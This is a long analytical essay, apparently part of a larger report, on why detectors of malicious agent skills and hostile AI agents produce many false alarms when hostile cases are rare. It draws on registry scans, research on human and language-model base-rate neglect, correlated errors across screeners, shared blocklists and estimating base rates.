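A precision of 2.3% may be much too pessimistic if benchmarks contain unusually difficult benign skills. The best evidence for this objection comes from Wang and colleagues' detector, MalSkills. It looks for sensitive operations in all of a skill's files and traces how they connect, for instance whether a password read in one file ends up in a message sent by another. On a benchmark of 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills, it caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 of the benign ones.

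Wang and colleagues then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they should have had about 7,500 false alarms, but MalSkills flagged only 620 skills in total. Human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 65%. With 7,500 false alarms and the same 400 true ones, precision would have been 5%.

If the reviewers were right, the 220 false alarms are 0.15% of the skills scanned, about one thirty-fourth of the benchmark rate. Even if all 620 alarms had been false, the rate would have been only 0.4%. Chance is not a good explanation for the gap either, because the benchmark's 5 false alarms in 100 are hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 1.6%.

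A different mix of benign skills can produce a gap like this. Suppose a detector flags 10% of benign skills that install software or use passwords, and no other benign skills. If half of the popular skills in a benchmark do either, the detector's false-alarm rate there is 5%. If only 4% of the skills in a whole registry do, the same detector's rate is 0.4%. The 4% is plausible because Liu and colleagues' first stage found something suspicious in only 4.4% of skills. MalSkills' false alarms on the benchmark also came mostly from skills with installation steps, scheduled tasks or similar operations.

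Precision also varies between registries. Reviewers confirmed about 0.6% of skills as malicious on both ClawHub and a smaller registry, Skills.rest. But false alarms were about ten times as common on Skills.rest, so precision was 52% there, compared with 91% on ClawHub.

However, the false-alarm rate may be low because MalSkills flagged a smaller share of both benign and malicious skills in the field than on the benchmark. If so, it missed more malicious skills than the benchmark suggests. Its detection rate in the field is unknown because nobody reviewed the 149,488 skills it passed.

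In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) deliberately accepted that their detector would miss some malicious skills. They set its threshold so high that it flagged no benign skill in the calibration data. At that threshold, it caught only 52% of malicious skills in a laboratory test. They scanned 134,934 skills from three registries and reviewed 359 that either this detector or a simpler version had flagged. Even if all 359 had been false alarms, they would have made up less than 0.3% of the skills scanned.

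The reported precision of 83% is less certain. It is based on the 131 skills that reviewers judged malicious and the 27 they judged benign. It excludes 80 offensive security tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers could not agree. If the tools count as false alarms, precision was between 36% and 70%, depending on how many of the disputed skills were malicious.

### Deployed scanners that flag more in the field

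Two scanners in use on ClawHub show the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues collected the registry's published results for NVIDIA's SkillSpector and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of 84,560 skills. On their benchmark, it had flagged only 7% to 22% of benign skills, depending on its settings. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reported a high-risk problem in 28.0% of ClawHub's skills. On the benchmark, where one such problem counted as an alarm, it had flagged 7% to 14% of benign skills.

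Unless a large share of ClawHub's skills are malicious, both scanners raise false alarms more often there than they did on the benchmark. This comparison is rough because ClawHub may use different versions of the scanners or different language models. But even if 1% of ClawHub's skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught them all, only about 2% of SkillSpector's warnings would be for malicious skills.

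Some of these warnings are justified for other reasons, such as careless code that an attacker could exploit. *After the Party* (2026) compares three ClawHub scanners with a reference judgement of whether each skill deserved a flag, and finds that their precision was between 51% and 75%. But a flag seldom meant that the scanner had identified an attack. The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. Such warnings might help a user avoid poorly written skills, but the user would learn little from them about whether a skill is an attack.

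The scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. In 23,702 of the 61,990 cases in *After the Party*, at least one scanner flagged a skill that another passed. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that of 27,111 skills from another registry, only 33 were flagged by all five scanners. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), scanners disagree partly because some concentrate on malicious code and others on risky instructions.

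The 2.3% precision estimate for skill-vetter could therefore be wrong in either direction. If its false-alarm rate fell as much in the field as MalSkills' apparently did, its precision would be about 45%. If the rate doubled, precision would be about 1%. A registry could narrow this range by running the detector on a random sample of its own skills. When malicious skills are rare, nearly all the sampled skills are benign, so the share flagged is close to the false-alarm rate, and the registry doesn't need to label the sample first. In 1,000 skills, the benchmark false-alarm rate would produce about 63 alarms, and a rate one thirty-fourth as high would produce about 2.

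## How people and language models misread alarms

A registry that screened its skills with skill-vetter could get 42 false alarms for each true one, and someone would have to decide what each alarm meant. Psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1970s. People tend to trust an alarm too much when they see only one, but after dealing with many false alarms they may trust them too little, and they tend to overlook rare targets.

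### Mistaking the detector's accuracy for the answer

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) argued that people judge whether a case belongs to a category by how closely it resembles that category, with little regard for how common the category is. In one experiment, participants read short personality descriptions and estimated how likely each person described was to be an engineer. Some were told that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that they came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

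In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman used Bayes' theorem to calculate that the odds of a given description belonging to an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the group with 70 engineers as in the group with 30. Someone who answered 50% for the group with 30 should therefore have answered 84% for the group with 70. But participants gave essentially the same answers for both groups.

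Other researchers used problems with explicit error rates, like those of a detector. One is the cab problem, studied by Bar-Hillel and by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a cab causes an accident at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Participants estimate the probability that it was.

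Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys (1978) asked students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. Eddy (1982) asked physicians how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports that 95 of Eddy's 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%.

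| Problem | Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 15% | 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| Casscells and colleagues | 0.1% | not given (100% assumed) | 5% | 2% | 95% |
| Eddy | 1% | 80% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 70–80% |

Each typical answer is close to a measure of the detector's accuracy. The witness is right 80% of the time, the mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 95% is 100% minus the false-positive rate. People seem to confuse the detection rate, P(alarm given hostile), with the precision, P(hostile given alarm).

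Gigerenzer and Hoffrage saw this confusion directly because they had participants write down their working. When a problem gave the base rate and both error rates as percentages, 23% of answers were within five percentage points of the detection rate. At least 9% of answers came from multiplying the base rate by the detection rate and stopping there. Someone who makes this mistake has used the base rate but will trust the alarm far too little. For Eddy's problem, the result is 0.8%, about a tenth of the correct answer.

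### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought people would do better with counts. They tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, on 15 problems that included the cab problem and Eddy's. In the count version of Eddy's problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

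Participants solved 46% of the problems when the figures were given as counts and 16% when they were given as percentages. A shorter version gave only the share of people who tested positive and the share who both tested positive and had the condition. Participants solved 50% of these problems with counts and 28% with percentages. An answer was scored as correct only if both the number and the working were right.

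Counts make the calculation easier because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is, so a person can divide true alarms by all alarms without thinking about the base rate. But this works only if the counts come from the population being screened, not from a test set with equal numbers of hostile and benign cases.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians also gave the correct answer 46% of the time with counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found lower average success rates of 24% with counts and 4% with percentages, so counts clearly help, but most people who are given them still get the answer wrong.

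An operator could apply the same idea by showing earlier results with each alarm, such as "10 of the last 110 alarms were true", so that the reader would not have to calculate anything. But the operator would first have to find out which earlier alarms were true.

### Objections to the experiments

In 1980, Bar-Hillel called the fallacy's robustness and generality "matters of established fact". Koehler (1996) disagreed, arguing that people rarely ignore base rates completely and that the weight they give them depends on how the problem is presented. In one version of the cab problem, green cabs cause 85% of accidents instead of making up 85% of cabs. The typical answer then falls from 80% to about 60%, probably because participants can see why the base rate matters.

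Koehler also objected that real situations seldom come with one obvious base rate. A registry judging a new skill could use the rate of malicious skills among all its skills, among those from new publishers, or among those that read passwords. Someone who ignores the rate for all skills may have good reason to think it doesn't fit the case. The objection is weaker for the laboratory problems, where the question supplies the relevant base rate.

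Birnbaum (1983) questioned whether 41% was the only correct answer to the cab problem. That answer assumes that the witness makes errors at the same rates on the street as in a test. But a witness who knows that most cabs are green may want stronger evidence before saying "blue".

The effect can be large. Suppose the witness was 80% accurate in a test with equal numbers of each colour, and on the street uses the threshold that produces the fewest errors. The standard model of such judgements assumes that the witness's impressions of each colour follow a bell curve. Under that model, the witness would call about 43% of blue cabs and 3% of green cabs "blue". A cab that the witness called blue would then have a 71% chance of being blue, which is not far from the usual answer of 80%.

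This does not make the usual answer to Eddy's problem correct, because the problem gives the test's error rates for the same group of women it asks about. It also matters little for a software detector with a fixed threshold. But people who review alarms may change their own thresholds when hostile cases are rare.

### Ignored alarms and missed targets

Axelsson assumed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found some support for this in a laboratory experiment where alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true.

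Suppose an operator did this with the 110 alarms from the opening example, of which 9% were true. The operator would check about 10 alarms and, if they were chosen at random, find about one of the 10 hostile counterparts. The detector would flag 99% of hostile counterparts, but the operator would find only 9%. An operator who could pick out the more suspicious alarms would do better.

People also miss rare targets even when they examine every case. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants search images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

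In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found similar results when participants looked for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. They suspected that participants often noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "no target" out of habit, so they let a second group press another key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of images with a target | Targets missed, no correction | Targets missed, correction allowed |
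|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained misses in slower work such as radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

The radiology experiment in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They missed 30% of the 50 cancers added to their ordinary work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, 7 were so visible that all six radiologists in the laboratory found them. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

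Rare kinds of target are especially easy to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at recognising common attacks may similarly overlook rare ones.

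Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

These misses reduce the combined detection rate of the detector and the human reviewer. If the reviewer examines only flagged cases, the base rate among those cases equals the detector's precision. Suppose reviewers missed hostile agents at the same rate as Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed tools without the correction key. If the detector caught 99% of hostile agents and had a precision of 10%, the combined detection rate would be 0.99 × 0.81, or 80%. With a precision of 2%, it would be 0.99 × 0.69, or 68%.

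A detector's false alarms can therefore make the person who checks them miss real threats, as well as take up their time. This effect could be much smaller in practice, because an analyst can spend several minutes on an alarm, while these participants usually answered in under three seconds.

### When rarity makes people more suspicious

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that rarity can also broaden what people count as a threat. They showed participants 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from very threatening to not very threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. After 200 faces, they made threatening faces rarer for some participants. Those participants began to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless, while the other participants' judgements did not change.

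The same thing happened when participants judged whether dots were blue or purple and whether research proposals were ethical. In the dot experiments, it happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent.

Feedback seems to explain why rarity makes people miss targets in some experiments and see too many in others. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer. Without feedback, the same participants called more of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed, so the difference came from how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

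Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that their mistakes are increasingly false alarms, and become more cautious about saying "blue". People without feedback notice only that they keep saying "not blue", and may suspect that they are missing some blue ones. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. As targets became rarer, participants with feedback missed more of them, and those without it raised more false alarms.

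Knowing the base rate can have the same effect as feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but told participants how common targets would be, and radiologists already know that cancer is rare in screening. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical experts to identify cancerous blood cells without telling them how common these were. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous as cancerous cells became rarer, although the experts changed less. Without feedback, both groups changed little or not at all. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe also conclude from earlier research that the tendency to see too many rare targets is weaker and less consistent than the tendency to miss them.

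Reviewers may dismiss true alarms or suspect too many benign people, depending on what they learn about past cases. An analyst who investigates every alarm soon learns that most are false and may start dismissing true ones. TSA rarely got such feedback at US airports, so its officers might have come to see more and more ordinary behaviour as suspicious, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The same could happen in an open multi-agent setting as it becomes safer. Reviewers without feedback might start flagging benign agents they would previously have passed. Their false-alarm rate would then rise as the base rate fell, and the number of agents they reported would hide some of the improvement.

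### Whether language models use base rates

Language models now review many alarms about agents, and the evidence on how they use base rates is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that presenting the numbers as counts reduces this neglect in language models, as it does in people. *BASIL* (2025) cites an experiment in which language models departed further from Bayes' theorem than people did when updating beliefs.

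Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, report better results for GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). In their first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. Across 420 sessions with each model, the second estimate was usually close to the result of applying Bayes' theorem to the model's other estimates.

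However, this test was easy because a model could ignore the base rate and still give the right answer. In at least 99% of sessions, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which meant that whoever performed surgery had to be the doctor. The order of the questions also mattered. Claude's final answer was 100% in all 210 sessions where it first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when that question came last.

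Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way. Both models condemned this person, and more strongly than human participants had in earlier research. They probably did so because assuming a doctor is a man conflicts with a norm against stereotyping. The models might not condemn someone for using a base rate for malicious software. But the result shows that a model can use a base rate in its own answer and still disapprove of someone else for using it.

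*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question labelled as a test of base-rate neglect, but the question is the Linda problem, which asks whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely, and answering correctly doesn't require a base rate.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that models asked for a probability often give one near 0% or 100%. Further evidence cannot raise a probability that is already at 100%, so researchers cannot measure whether that evidence influenced the model. This tendency could also make models misread alarms, since the correct probability after an alarm is often between those extremes.

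None of these experiments tested how a model judges another agent after an alarm, and no published study seems to have done so. A researcher could give a model the same alarm about a counterpart, vary the base rate of hostile agents from 50% to 0.1%, and see whether the model becomes more willing to deal with the counterpart as the rate falls. Some trials should omit the base rate, because a model that can apply Bayes' theorem given all the figures might still take an alarm at face value when nobody tells it how rare hostile agents are.

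## How false alarms add up when agents meet many others

The false-alarm rates in the earlier examples apply to a single encounter, but an agent in an open multi-agent setting has many. If it meets n benign counterparts and its detector flags each with probability f, it expects to make nf false accusations. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a 1% false-alarm rate and 200 benign counterparts, the agent will make two false accusations on average and has an 87% chance of making at least one. The table gives this chance for other numbers.

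| Benign counterparts | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |

To keep the expected number of false accusations constant, the false-alarm rate f has to fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of encounters. Keeping the chance of any false accusation in 200 encounters to at most 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. For 2,000 encounters, the rate has to be about 1 in 39,000.

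Not every busy agent needs such a good detector. Precision doesn't depend on n, and if a false alarm only means turning away one possible partner, the agent loses 1% of its benign partners whether it meets 200 or 20,000. The total number of false alarms matters more when someone has to investigate each one, as Axelsson's security officer did, or when a single false accusation could drive away the agent's main customer.

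If the errors are not independent, the expected number of false accusations stays the same, but the chance of making at least one can change greatly. Suppose all 200 counterparts run the same software, so the detector flags either all of them or none. The expected number is still two, but the agent now has a 99% chance of making no false accusations and a 1% chance of making 200.

Detectors for AI agents often have false-alarm rates well above 1%. Al-Lawati and colleagues compared Bot-Mod with six other methods in communities not used for calibration. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.3% (Bot-Mod on posts) to 32% (another method on comments). At 3.3%, a screener would more likely than not make at least one false accusation in 21 benign posts, and at 32%, in two benign comments. These calculations assume that errors are independent, and the rates come from tests on synthetic agents.

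### One benign agent and many screeners

The same formula applies to a benign agent that approaches many screeners. If 50 screeners each have a 1% false-alarm rate and err independently, the agent has a 40% chance of at least one rejection. It has almost no chance of being rejected by all 50, so it can nearly always find someone to deal with.

Now suppose all 50 screeners use the same detector and threshold and judge each agent on the same information. They would all reject the same 1% of benign agents and accept the other 99%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 benign agents in each case.

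| Number of screeners that reject the agent | Agents, if errors are independent | Agents, if all share one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 605 | 990 |
| 1 | 306 | 0 |
| 2 | 76 | 0 |
| 3 to 49 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 |

Both cases produce about 500 false rejections. Independent detectors spread them over nearly 400 agents, most of which lose only one of their 50 partners. With the shared detector, ten agents lose all 50 partners, which could put a trading agent out of business, and the other 990 lose none.

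Sharing a detector also concentrates misses on fewer hostile agents. If 50 screeners use separate detectors that each catch 70% of hostile agents and err independently, every hostile agent gets past about 15 screeners. If they all share one such detector, 30% of hostile agents get past all 50 screeners and the rest get past none.

### When many screeners use one algorithm

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in hiring, where they call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one of them alone. Other work looks at the people turned away. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was rejected repeatedly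 and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring such exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. A value of 1 means failures coincide as often as chance would predict. If two screeners each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will reject 0.01% of benign agents. If they share a detector, both will reject the same 1%, and the measure is 100.

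Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether models that share training data fail the same people. They trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally made the models in a set fail the same people more often, with some exceptions. On German credit data, both kinds of set had almost the same error rates, so an audit of each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

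Building classifiers on the same large model had less predictable effects. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on the same image model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch. With text, how many failures they had in common depended on how the researchers adapted the model. Two screeners built on the same language model may therefore make different mistakes, but an operator would have to test this.

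Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

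Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none, and if they had all used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of their rejections were shared errors.

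*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The models chose between pairs of job candidates in 76 occupations. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and in 17.3% afterwards. If each model had independently rejected half the candidates, the figure would have been about 1%.

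Most of the increase came from models agreeing about candidates for reasons other than race, gender or age, probably because post-training made them give more weight to qualifications. But the models also shared a bias against older candidates. After post-training, at least nine of them rejected 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, although both groups had the same qualifications. Detectors for hostile agents could also share a bias, for example against agents built with an unusual programming framework.

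These hiring results can't be used to estimate how many benign agents a group of hostility detectors would exclude, because the hiring models rejected at least half of the candidates and a useful detector rejects far fewer. But they do make fully independent errors look unlikely. Suppose half of each detector's 1% false-alarm rate comes from a flaw that all 50 detectors share, and the other half from independent errors. About 23% of benign agents would then be rejected at least once, and 0.5% would be rejected by every detector. Adding more detectors with the same flaw would not get that 0.5% accepted.

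### The objection that someone always gets the job

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics exaggerate the danger of monoculture. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant whom every employer ranks second can still get a job, because the top candidate takes only one. A shared algorithm may even have advantages, since Peng and Garg (2023) found in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that, all else being equal, it gives more applicants their first choice.

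The argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if employers hired everyone whose score passed a fixed threshold, an applicant would be more likely to find work when employers used different algorithms. But they reply that it is unrealistic to assume there would be more jobs in that case.

When an employer rejects one applicant for a job, another can get it, but screening for hostility often uses a fixed threshold, with no limit on how many agents can pass. A registry can list any number of benign skills, and many agents can deal with any number of benign counterparts. When 50 such screeners share a detector, nobody takes the place of the benign agents they wrongly reject. An agent that needs only one supplier is more like the employer, since rejecting one benign supplier gives the business to another.

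Hedden and Raghavan also mention a proposal for firms to randomise some of their decisions. Suppose 50 screeners share a detector, and each accepts a random 5% of the counterparts it flags. A wrongly flagged agent would have a 92% chance of being accepted by at least one screener. But a correctly flagged hostile agent would have the same chance, and it may need only one victim.

### Ending a relationship after one alarm

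False alarms also accumulate when an agent deals with the same counterpart many times. If each round has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm ends the relationship for good, a benign relationship lasts 100 rounds on average, and half end within 69 rounds.

The loss depends on how long the relationship would otherwise have lasted. If it had a 10% chance of ending naturally in each round, it would last 10 rounds on average without false alarms and 9.2 with them. If that chance were 1%, false alarms would cut the average from 100 rounds to about 50. Permanent exclusion therefore does the most harm to agents that depend on long relationships.

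Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

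In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every punishment follows a false alarm. The firms know this but still have to carry out the punishment, because if they ignored low prices, each firm would gain by producing more than its share and the agreement would collapse. Responding to the alarms is therefore rational even though their precision is zero.

The punishments can be temporary. In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The cartel then operates for 40 weeks on average between punishments, or 80% of the time. With permanent punishment, the cartel would end after an average of 40 weeks.

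An agent could suspend a counterpart for ten rounds after an alarm instead of excluding it permanently. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would deal with a benign counterpart in 91% of rounds. But with a detection rate of 70%, it would also deal with a hostile counterpart in 12.5% of rounds, whereas permanent exclusion would limit that counterpart to 1.4 rounds on average. Suspension makes sense if a hostile counterpart can do only a little harm in each round, such as overcharging for a small order, but not if it can empty a bank account in one round.

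The cartel's reason for punishing false alarms also applies only to counterparts that respond to incentives. A supplier tempted to overcharge may behave better if it expects a suspension, but a hijacked agent probably won't.

### Forgiveness when mistakes are common

Experiments suggest people become more forgiving when they know mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the main version, the computer reversed one in eight of the players' choices. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

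When the rewards were high enough to sustain cooperation, players still cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds just after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. The successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after punishing a partner.

This leniency is reasonable because a single defection was weak evidence of bad intentions. A partner who always tried to cooperate would appear to defect in one round out of eight, and a partner who always tried to defect would appear to in seven out of eight, so one defection had a likelihood ratio of 7. If one partner in ten always tried to defect and the rest always tried to cooperate, a partner who defected in the first round would still more likely be a cooperator.

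*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares ways to repair tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. When both players use it, one mistake can start a long series of retaliations. A generous version, which sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, does well against players who have not adapted to errors. A contrite version, which accepts retaliation for its own mistaken defections without striking back, restores cooperation even faster against players who have adapted.

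Contrition is less useful against false alarms, because it only works if the agent at fault knows it made a mistake. An agent that wrongly refuses to deal with a benign counterpart believes the refusal was justified. If the counterpart retaliates, the agent may treat this as further evidence of hostility. Generosity doesn't have this problem, since an agent can ignore some alarms without knowing which are false.

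### Shared blocklists

Agents can protect one another by sharing a list of counterparts that have set off alarms, so that a hostile agent caught by one can no longer harm the others. But a single false alarm also cuts a benign agent off from every agent that shares the list.

A shared blocklist can do much more harm than a shared detector. Suppose 50 agents with independent detectors screen the same newcomer, and one report is enough to put it on the list. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the list blocks 40% of benign newcomers. Without the list, those newcomers would mostly have lost one or two partners each. The table compares several arrangements after all 50 agents have screened each newcomer, assuming a 70% detection rate.

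| Arrangement | Benign agents blocked by all 50 | Hostile agents blocked by all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent detectors, no list | almost none | almost none |
| Independent detectors, one report needed | 40% | almost all |
| Independent detectors, three reports needed | 1.4% | almost all |
| Independent detectors, five reports needed | 0.015% | almost all |
| One shared detector, with or without a list | 1% | 70% |

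At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 newcomers include 10 hostile agents. If one report is enough to put an agent on the list, the list will contain all 10 and about 3,950 benign agents, a precision of 0.25%. If it takes five reports, it will contain the 10 hostile agents and one or two benign ones.

The five-report rule works this well only if the reports are independent. If the 50 agents share a detector, a benign agent that triggers one false alarm triggers 50, which look like overwhelming evidence. The count also rises without new evidence if an agent rejects a counterpart because of earlier reports and then files its own. An attacker who controls five agents could use the rule to block a benign competitor.

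These figures are calculations, but single judgements have also cut software off from many users in practice. Registries removed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had reported, including 34 that Yang and colleagues later judged benign. If Yang and colleagues were right, those 34 false alarms affected everyone who might have installed the skills. BlindGuard, from Miao and colleagues, has a similar effect within a group, because it cuts a flagged agent's links to all the others, regardless of their own experience with that agent.

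Reports also have to expire. In the example, a benign agent that deals with all 50 others in every round receives one false report every two rounds on average. If the list never deletes reports, the agent will reach five reports after about ten rounds, and every active benign agent will eventually be blocked.

A reputation system that only counts complaints can rank a benign agent below a hostile one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a benign agent with 1,000 dealings will have about 10 complaints, while a hostile agent with 10 dealings will have about 7 if the detection rate is 70%. Dividing complaints by dealings corrects this, giving 1% for the benign agent and 70% for the hostile one. The system therefore also needs to record dealings that drew no complaints, which a blocklist doesn't do.

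## Estimating the share of hostile agents

Every precision figure needs a base rate, and nobody gives one to an agent in an open setting. The agent can see how often its detector raises an alarm, but not how many of its counterparts are hostile. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can in principle work backwards from the alarm rate, a, which combines true and false alarms:

a = pd + (1 − p)f

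Solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (d − f)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator estimates the share of hostile agents by subtracting the alarms that an entirely benign population would cause, then scaling up the remainder to allow for missed hostile agents. Two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

### Why the estimate fails when hostile agents are rare

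If a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 1.1% of counterparts, the estimated base rate is 0.10%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.8%, the same alarms imply a base rate of 0.31%. If it is 1.1%, the estimate is zero, and if it is 1.2%, the estimate is negative.

The detection rate affects the estimate much less than the false-alarm rate does. If the detection rate were 50% instead of 99%, the estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.20%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate because the method subtracts that rate from a nearly equal alarm rate. When hostile agents are common, the two rates are further apart and the method works well. With an alarm rate of 20%, changing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.8% only moves the estimate from 19.4% to 19.6%.

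Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 benign counterparts, and even then the estimated base rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. The agent must also be sure that these counterparts are benign. If one in 1,000 of them is hostile, the measured false-alarm rate will be about 1.1% and the estimated base rate will be zero. A registry can use a random sample of skills to estimate roughly how many false alarms to expect, but not to measure the false-alarm rate for this formula.

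Estimating the base rate from a scanner's benchmark error rates can give absurd results. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that caught 95% of malicious skills on a benchmark and flagged about 24% of benign ones. On ClawHub, it flagged only 3.7% of all skills, which gives an estimated base rate of −28%. In *After the Party*, two scanners' error rates on a pool of 276 skills give very different estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that deserve a flag, about 43% for the language-model scanner and about −80% for VirusTotal. The pool was unrepresentative, at least for VirusTotal, whose published scores imply that it flagged about 19% of the pool but only 8% of ClawHub.

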